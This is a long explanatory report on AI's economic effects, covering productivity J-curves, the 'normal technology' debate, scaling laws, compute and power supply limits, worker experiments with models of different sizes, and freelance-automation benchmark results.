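| 0 | 0 | $10.0m | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | $11.0m | 0 | $0.4m | 110 | 106 |
| 4 onward | 4 | $10.6m | $0.4m | $0.4m | 106 | 106 |

The corrected figure adds the asset built to the goods produced and subtracts the yield of the existing asset. In years one and two, measured productivity is 10% lower, although the firm is creating as much value as before. Between years two and three, measured productivity jumps by 22%, although the true gain is 6%. From year four, the two errors cancel out. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J.

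Nobody can look up the value of these assets, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If a dollar of computer equipment is associated with much more than a dollar of stock-market value, they attribute the excess to the training and reorganisation that came with the equipment. Market power or an investment bubble could also raise share prices, which would make the estimate too high.

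With this correction, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the level of American TFP 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened because official statistics understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. This is meaningful but far too small to explain why labour productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points after 2004. The largest effects came from software, and those from AI were still small.

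### Tests on factories that use AI

The best test of the J-curve for AI so far uses US Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturers, with detailed data for 2017 and 2021. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that factories lost productivity when they adopted AI and gained in the medium term. The researchers attribute the losses to real adjustment costs as well as mismeasurement, whereas the firm in the worked example only appears to do worse for two years. Adopters accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff, and an earlier version of the study reports that profitability fell too.

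Early adopters grew faster later on if they got through the initial losses. A manager deciding whether to adopt AI cannot know in advance whether the factory will get through them, and the average return to trying is lower than the survivors' growth suggests. Established firms had the most difficulty, according to MIT Sloan, where McElheran is a digital fellow.

Even in 2021, only 22.8% of American plants used any AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The share was far lower when weighted by how intensively plants used it. Plants that already had cloud computing and predictive analytics were more likely to adopt AI. These data predate ChatGPT, so they describe AI built into industrial processes and offer little evidence about chatbots on office computers.

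### AI as normal technology

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI as a whole. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not imply a small effect. They argue that invention, application and adoption each have a speed limit, and that speeding up one does not remove the limits on the others.

Narayanan's slides list what slows each stage of progress. Invention slows when researchers crowd into the same few ideas. Application slows because a product has to work reliably, and developers discover many of its failures only once it is in use, as self-driving cars showed. Adoption slows because people need time to learn what a tool is good for. Companies then have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change, the stage he compares to factory electrification. The essay concludes that diffusion takes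 decades.

The later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but few of them may use it. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI speeds up the steps that matter most. Earlier software already delivered many of the easy gains, and the remaining ones often depend on regulation. In law and scientific research, they expect competition to offset much of the benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, the court has more to read and neither client is better off.

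Some of their evidence is out of date. They argued that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after its first two months, because it took about another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The slowdown they described did not last, but this does not refute them, because they care about how intensively people use AI and what they use it for.

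### Why AI might spread faster

The most obvious difference between AI and electrification is the equipment each requires. A factory owner needed motors, wiring and often a new building, whereas an office worker can open an AI tool on a computer already on the desk. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a personal computer was expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use. They concede that instant deployment has probably sped up diffusion slightly.

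A forum post, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), answers that smartphones, search engines and social media are a better comparison because they spread within years. It adds that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own systems. The comparison supports fast adoption more than fast economic gains, because growth in American output per hour slowed while smartphones and social media were spreading.

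AI may also do some of the reorganising, which would be a more important difference. An AI system can write the software that connects a company's databases, document how a process works and train the staff who will use it, whereas an electric motor could not draw up a new factory layout. According to the post, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code. If AI halved the work of redesign in the example above, measured productivity would fall to 95 instead of 90, or recover a year sooner. Cheaper software and expertise would remove some of the obstacles that slowed electrification, but would do less about managers who resist change, rules that require a human signature, or old equipment that still earns money.

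The post's broadest objection is that electricity is the wrong precedent for AI. It argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools to think and work with, while AI could eventually replace their thinking and work, and that slow adoption reflects institutions and tells us little about the technology. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large AI's effects will eventually be, which cannot be settled by how quickly earlier technologies were adopted.

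### What the precedents can decide

David and Wright thought the analogy with electrification justified patience with computers in the 1990s, but could not prove that a surge was coming, or when. The computer boom was already under way as they wrote, and it makes their analogy look better than it would have if no boom had come. Economists also rarely write about promising technologies that stayed disappointing. Weak early productivity figures are consistent with a J-curve, but also with a technology that never delivers much.

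The precedents are more useful for showing what to look for. In Senate testimony titled *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) asks whether companies can add AI to existing processes or must redesign them, as electricity required. If adding AI is enough, established firms should gain about as quickly as new ones, but if redesign is necessary, new firms and thoroughly reorganised ones should pull ahead first, as the all-electric cotton mills did. The factory data up to 2021 fit the second pattern, but they predate the AI tools that could do part of the redesign.

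## AI models since 2020: what more compute bought and what limits its supply

The AI tools that might shorten a reorganisation exist because developers have trained models with more and more compute. OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 18 quintillion operations to train in 2018. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took nearly an octillion, about 50 million times as many. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) takes these figures from the New York Times. Across all notable AI models, training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

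### How prediction error falls with compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that this error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. The general form of such a scaling law is

L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

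where L is the error after training with C operations and a is a constant. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can be sure which name a novelist will choose for the next character. The second term is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.05 and treated all of the error as reducible. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

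In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute, because it was trained on more than four times as much text. Their formula included a floor, a level of error that more compute can't remove. Its fitted values imply that the error above the floor falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.15. On that estimate, tenfold compute cuts this error by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Much of the difference between this figure and the earlier estimate of a million times comes from the assumption about the floor, which nobody can observe directly.

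Bengio and colleagues report that the relation has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They stress that it is an observed regularity that could break down beyond the tested range, and that it predicts technical scores, not value to users. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

### Why a small fall in error can matter

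An 11% cut in error from ten times the spending can mean a much larger improvement on hard tokens, because the error is an average over all tokens and most are easy. Suppose that tokens requiring a calculation or an inference account for a fifth of the error, and that predictions of the other tokens no longer improve. The error on the hard tokens must then fall by more than half to produce an 11% fall in the total.

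Errors also compound over a long task. If a job needs 500 correct steps in a row and each step fails 1% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.7% of the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises the job's success rate to 8%, about twelve times as high.

Still, compounding can't fully explain the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which the length of software task that models completed half the time grew from a few seconds of human work in 2019 to 2.5 hours in 2025. In the 500-step example, halving the error rate only doubles this length. Going from seconds to hours this way would require cutting the error rate more than a thousandfold, far more than the scaling laws allow. Developers also trained models directly on long tasks and taught them to notice and correct their own mistakes.

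### The capability record

Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test reveals little about which model is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, estimating each test's difficulty from the results of models that took several of them. Globaia, which republishes the data, explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the differences between scores are meaningful.

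| Release | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Since then, the best score measured by Epoch AI has risen by 14 points a year. Models that don't reason this way improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the latest model is above even the faster trend. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the best score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year.

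Scores rose steadily as compute grew exponentially, a log-linear relation like those in chess and weather forecasting. GPT-4 took about 21 septillion operations to train, by the usual estimate, and GPT-6 Astra took about 940 septillion. GPT-6 Astra used 45 times as much compute and scored 43 points higher, a gain of about 26 points per tenfold increase in compute. As with weather forecasting, that gain reflects both the added compute and everything else that improved alongside it.

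### How much of the progress came from compute

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives annual growth rates of about 1.5-fold for compute per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on chips and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. Together these raise effective compute about elevenfold a year, close to the twelvefold estimate that Ord used. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for roughly 38% of that growth, cheaper chips for 17% and algorithms for 45%. Some estimates put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, which would raise its share to 58%. Compute itself, through spending and cheaper chips, therefore accounts for about two-fifths to just over half of the growth.

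The contribution of longer reasoning is harder to separate. The index allows one fairly clean comparison, because the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its ordinary model V3 and released them less than a month apart. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the slower pace. Subtracting that slower pace of 6 points a year from the recent pace of 14 suggests that reasoning supplies more than half of recent progress. This probably overstates its share, since developers also moved their best people and most of their new training methods to reasoning models. Reasoning is also partly an algorithmic advance and partly a use of extra compute, so its share overlaps with those of algorithms and compute.

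### The case that returns are falling

Ord's objection that each step takes a large multiple of the compute used for the last also applies to longer reasoning, which uses the extra compute again for every answer. Developers teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens but show only whether the answer was right, while ordinary training provides a correction at every token. From charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, Ord estimated that the same gain takes either 100 times more inference compute or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Such increases were practical while reinforcement learning used a tiny part of training compute. Once it uses a large part, another tenfold increase raises the total several times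 over.

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue that cheap models will catch up. Suppose reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, and a leader has 1,000 times as much compute as a follower. The leader's reducible error is then 35% of the follower's, so the gap between them is 65% of the follower's. If better chips and methods later give both of them 1,000 times more effective compute, both reducible errors and the gap between them shrink to 35% of what they were. Even if the leader pulls further ahead in spending, the gap can't exceed the follower's own reducible error, which keeps falling as chips and methods improve.

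In an older forecast, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated how returns diminish as spending on computing rises. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs it wrote that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would raise the share to about 80%, and a trillion to only 90%.

### How the forecasts have fared

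CSET noted at the time that the record pass rates were already above those figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. Gains from any fixed method were shrinking, but developers got better results by adopting new methods. Reasoning models repeated this on a larger scale after 2024. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the most pessimistic one, capabilities stay largely unchanged after 2025. The index has since risen 19 points. The slowdown Ord forecasts begins in 2027, so his forecast is still untested.

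China offers a rough test of the MIT argument about cheap models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3 points in January 2025, by 9 in mid-June 2026 and by 5 after Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, were four months behind the leaders in the first half of 2026, a delay that had grown slightly since October 2025. These figures don't look like convergence, but they don't refute the MIT argument, because it concerns prediction error over a longer period and equal gaps in error need not be equal gaps in ability.

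Cheap models quickly catch up with any fixed level of ability. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year. Assuming a more cautious fourfold fall each year, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. For many users, a fixed level is enough. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judges the record-holding model no better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends the record-holder for long or difficult tasks. The return to frontier compute therefore depends on how much valuable work is long or difficult enough to need the best models.

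A high index score also doesn't mean a model can do an employee's job competently. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from Epoch AI's work to six models, including the two with the highest index scores. None met the standard the organisation expects of its staff.

### An argument for increasing returns

Diminishing returns to training don't settle what happens when a company has more chips for every purpose. Epoch AI points out that a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Let T be training compute and I inference compute. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. Better training also lets a model do a given job with less inference. If ten times the training compute saves a factor of 10^c in inference, then

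output ∝ I · T^c

Doubling the number of chips doubles both T and I, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c), so there are increasing returns whenever c is above zero. Epoch AI's best guess for c is about 1, with wide uncertainty. At that value, doubling the chips quadruples output.

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because training can be traded for inference over only a few orders of magnitude. At some point, more training stops improving a given task, since no method can produce a token with less than one operation. The formula also leaves out prices, and a company that quadruples its output of legal summaries may find that nobody wants the last half of them. Within those limits, the argument is sound, and it explains how returns to training can fall while returns to the industry's total stock of chips rise.

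### Whether compute can keep growing

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Bogaart and colleagues report that growth in the compute manufacturers add each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity must eventually slow to match it.

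The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Most AI compute is still outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10 and 40% of the world's AI chips. A company that wants four times more compute each year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold must raise its share by 60% a year. It would own every chip after about five years if it started with 10%, or after about two years if it started with 40%.

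Money buys compute more slowly as the sums increase. Epoch AI estimated the time from planning to use at different levels of investment:

| What a company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
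| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the lead time by about a year, though a caveat in the same essay implies eight months, or possibly four. Longer lead times delay further investment because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. If trends up to mid-2025 continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

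So far, growth in the leading companies' purchases of compute has not slowed as expected. The essay assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. The company's spending on compute has been tripling each year, and Anthropic's has been quadrupling, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. One reason may be that builders have finished data centres faster than usual. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

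Data on training runs support the prediction more strongly. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the compute used in the largest known run grew about threefold a year, compared with 4.3-fold for notable models since 2010. CSET had also noticed signs of slowing in the largest runs. But developers have disclosed too little to estimate the compute used for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, and some of these may have used more than the largest known run. If growth in compute did slow, progress on the index sped up despite this.

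### Chips, memory and power

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that the company planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers were asking for more. New factories take years to build, so orders placed today will mostly affect supply near the end of the decade. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless cite an estimate that chip production could support training runs 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, while existing trends would require runs only 10,000 times larger.

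Memory has also become scarce. Alderson, a software developer, reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. This is a retail price for ordinary computers, so it is only indirect evidence about the specialised memory in AI chips. Alderson expects shortages of memory, power and construction workers to delay many data centres, however much their owners can pay.

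The largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, according to Bengio and colleagues, compared with 1.2 gigawatts at OpenAI's planned Stargate site. They judge that the United States is adding enough power, and enough connections between distant data centres, for runs of about 10 gigawatts. Forecasters they cite expect AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. Epoch AI, in a report for Google DeepMind, concluded that limits on power, chips and data can each probably be overcome by then.

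### Money and sites

Frontier models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but the equipment costs far more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the price of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, a site large enough for the biggest training run of 2030 would cost $200 billion to $800 billion. Only part of that would count toward the cost of the run, because the owner could use the site for many other purposes.

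Views differ on whether a lack of finance will limit the supply of compute. The Information reported from a panel of data-centre executives that capital, not compute, was becoming the main bottleneck. Their companies are smaller than the technology giants and depend heavily on outside finance. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier AI companies. However, in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and continued growth would depend on lenders' confidence as well as on profits. Patel (2026), a chip analyst, discusses in the podcast interview *Dylan Patel*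 whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by 2030 could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries. That is speculative, but if it happened, people who never use AI companies' products would bear some of the cost.

Local opposition has become another limit on the supply of computing power. On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. A town's vote mostly moves a project elsewhere, with some delay.

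A statewide pause would be harder to avoid. Linford (2026), in *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that 13 states will host 70% of the American capacity planned for 2028. Ten of them elected governors on the same day as the local votes, and nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new construction. The technical forecasts to 2030 deal mainly with chips, power and data, so they may underestimate this obstacle.

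### The same chips have to serve customers

Developers can use much of the same equipment to train a model or to run it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran one large open model. The estimate depends on how much text the model has to process. A model processes a request in one pass but generates its reply one token at a time. For each token of the reply, the chip must fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the conversation from memory. Each fetch of the parameters can serve many users, but every user has a separate record, and fetching long records takes up most of the memory's capacity to move data.

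| Length of request, in tokens | Replies the chips could produce, in tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could therefore handle short questions easily, but might already be too few if most demand came from AI agents, which work through long documents and large bodies of code. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* later found that the capacity to run agents was growing faster, but still less than half as fast as demand. Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand because they include search summaries that nobody asked for and don't account for the size of the models.

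The shortage of computing power has already affected users. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits, OpenAI paused sign-ups for one product, and GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of the best models. The price of Anthropic's best models had not risen by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 came out considerably cheaper than its predecessor, so companies seem to be rationing access through limits more than through higher prices.

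A shortage of this kind is a deployment bottleneck. Unlike a slow clinical trial, it would ease with more compute, but only once the factories and data centres are built. Until then, every chip a company uses to train the next model or run research experiments is unavailable to users of the current one. Dylan Patel thinks the balance is shifting towards training. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, and they should lose little by switching because those models are improving quickly. Customers who need the strongest models for long tasks have no such substitute.

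## Office and freelance work: experiments with weaker and stronger models

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 19 points a year after August 2025, but it isn't obvious how much a point is worth to an office. One way to find out is to give many people the same job, randomly assign each a model, and compare the speed and quality of their work. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run two such experiments. Most trials of AI at work compare one model with no model, so an employer can learn from them only whether to buy AI at all. Merali used 13 models in each experiment, enough to fit a curve relating people's output to the compute used to train their model.

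### Translators

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr. Each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They translated the first text unaided, to measure their ability, and the other five with one of the models or, in a small control group, with none. Experienced translators graded the results out of seven, and a grade of six or more earned a $2 bonus.

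For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators took 12.3% less time, saving about 51 seconds from an average of seven minutes. Their grades rose by a quarter of a point and their earnings per minute by 16.1%. When Merali estimated the percentage change in time instead of the change in seconds, the saving was about 9%.

The slower translators gained the most. Those who took longer than the median on the text they translated unaided saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase in computing power, compared with 4.9% for the faster half. Merali calls the slower half lower-skilled, but the groups were divided only by speed, and a slow worker has more minutes to save.

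Participants with access to any model took 31% less time than those without one. That figure is less certain than the curve because the group without AI did only 108 of the 1,500 tasks and had only about 22 people. The models also spanned only a little over two orders of magnitude in compute.

### Consultants, data analysts and managers

For the second experiment, reported in a follow-up also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and only about 10% of applicants passed the screening. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct an analyst's unreliable report on manufacturing in Greece, using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund. Each task paid $15, and a grade of five or more out of seven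 doubled the pay.

People took 5.9% less time on tasks for each tenfold increase in their model's training compute, and about 8% less for each year newer the model was. At 8% a year, the time for a task would halve in a little over eight years.

The compute figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more, and the consultants were slightly slower with larger models. Before the trial began, Merali publicly registered the effect of compute on productivity as the main analysis. The main test therefore gave no clear answer, and the better-known 8% figure is based on models' release dates. The registered plan also covered five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, and 16 models, but Merali reports on three professions and 13 models. Such changes are common, but they weaken the protection that registration gives against selective reporting.

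Merali reports that access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, but that percentage is relative to 69 cents, the regression's estimate for a single reference task. The whole control group averaged 98 cents per minute, and people with AI earned 49 cents more, a rise of 50%.

Even 50% looks odd given that the average task took 25.0 minutes with AI and 26.7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mismatch arises because a few very fast workers can greatly raise average earnings per minute. If two people each spend 25 minutes on a $15 task, they earn 60 cents a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, their average time is still 25 minutes, but their earnings per minute average $1.67. AI seems to have made some people extremely fast while changing the typical worker's time much less.

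### How much of the yearly gain came from compute

The compute used to train these models grew about sixfold a year, which is 0.78 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 5.9% per tenfold increase, compute accounts for about 4.6 of the 8 percentage points, and better algorithms account for the other 3.4. Using unrounded figures, Merali attributes 56% to compute, close to the range that the growth rates of spending, chips and algorithms implied for effective compute.

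The two figures describe different groups of people, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The 5.9% figure comes from comparing only people who had a model. The 8% figure also includes the control group, whom Merali treats as if they had a model released in November 2022. Part of the yearly gain may therefore come from having any AI at all, but the subtraction counts it as algorithmic progress. Conversely, some of the 4.6 points attributed to compute may come from better algorithms, because larger models are usually newer and better designed, and the compute estimate doesn't hold the release date constant. The confidence interval is so wide that compute could account for none of the yearly gain or all of it.

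The time needed falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.03 for the office tasks and 0.04 for translation. Both exponents are near the low end of the 0.02 to 0.11 range that Thompson and colleagues found for chess, weather forecasting and other older uses of computing. Each doubling of compute appears to help people doing office work with AI about as little as it helped weather forecasters.

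### Better models, unchanged grades

Merali also had the models do the analytical and writing tasks on their own and asked the same kind of expert to grade the answers.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 | Change per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Professional without AI | 3.5 | |
| Professional with a model | 4.3 | none detectable |
| Weaker model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | +0.5 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to above 6 | +0.5 |

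People improved the weaker models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse. The flat trend in assisted work is unlikely to be due to chance, since the upper end of the confidence interval is a rise of about 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computing power, well below the rise for the models alone.

Merali suggests that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, and lower the quality of much better work towards their own level. Merali also suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough, but this fits the pay scheme poorly, because the bonus began at a grade of five and the average grade was 4.3. Anyone with a top model could have pasted in its answer, finished within minutes and probably doubled their pay. Most evidently did not know how good the answer was, or did not dare to submit it.

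Submissions graded zero or one earned nothing, and Merali writes that such grades typically reflected ignored instructions or signs of bot use. Participants who knew this might have rewritten the model's good answer to make it look like their own. They may also have prompted the model poorly. Each model working alone received the complete task, whereas a participant could ask for help with one paragraph and write the rest. Participants rated their own use of the model at only 3.6 out of 5. The graders may also have preferred the polished prose that large models produce, in which case the gap in real usefulness is smaller than the gap in grades. The experiment was not designed to separate these causes.

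Translators' grades did rise with compute, so the plateau is not universal. One possible reason is that a bilingual reader can see at once whether a sentence is right, while a manager can't quickly tell whether a 500-word memo agrees with two long reports, and so has little basis for trusting a good draft over a bad one. If so, people gain from a stronger model in proportion to how easily they can check its work. The comparison is only suggestive, since the translators also worked with an earlier set of models, which may have exceeded their own skill by less.

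Both experiments used short tasks and recruits who would never meet their client. Participants in the second also had only a chat window. This mattered most for what Merali calls agentic tasks, which require several steps in other programs, such as building a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The model could describe those steps, but the person had to carry them out. Even so, the trial gives little reason to think that progress was slower on agentic tasks. With full controls for people's background and experience, time fell by 9.6% per year of model progress on agentic tasks and 10.5% on the others. Without full controls, Merali reports falls of 4.8% and 10.7%.

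### Projects handed over whole

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replace freelancers altogether. It used 240 projects, mostly paid work that professionals had already completed, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver finished work. Three human judges compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good, with no credit for partial success.

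In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5% of the total. These were cheap projects, together worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Agents often failed in crude ways, such as delivering corrupt files or eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a success rate of 41.3%.

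| Result published | Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The pass rate doubled over the last five index points. A project fails if any essential part of it is bad, so a modest improvement in the model can make many projects pass at once. Ord's critics described this kind of threshold. It doesn't appear in Merali's trials because a person finishes every task, whatever the model can do.

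Better models account for only part of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until accepting it. This setup uses more inference compute on every job. Training compute, inference compute and methods changed together, so the gain can be stated per year but not per tenfold increase in compute.

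The agents failed at long projects no more often than at short ones. This is surprising if errors compound with every step, as they do in programming tests. The type of work mattered more. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly.

AI models are also poor at checking such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models' projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was meant to show was malformed. To notice this, a reviewer has to open the design file and look at the geometry.

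### When a client would use the agent

The pass rate determines whether a client saves money by trying an agent first and hiring a person if it fails. If an attempt costs $150, the most that the July test allowed for Claude Fable 5, and 15.8% of attempts succeed, the client saves money only on projects that would cost more than $949 from a freelancer. If 41.3% succeed, the break-even price falls to $363. The median project still costs less than that, though the average project now costs well over it. Most attempts may cost less than $150, which would lower the break-even price further.

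This leaves out the cost of checking the work. The judges in the original test needed only 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the agent's version with a professional's finished one, which a real client wouldn't have. A client who can't recognise a faked rendering could pay for it and discover the fault during construction.

The index also covers only part of freelance work. Its projects come from 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, plus some from elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds, along with some programming that judges could not inspect in a browser. Each project comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files, whereas much of an office job is working out what needs to be done.

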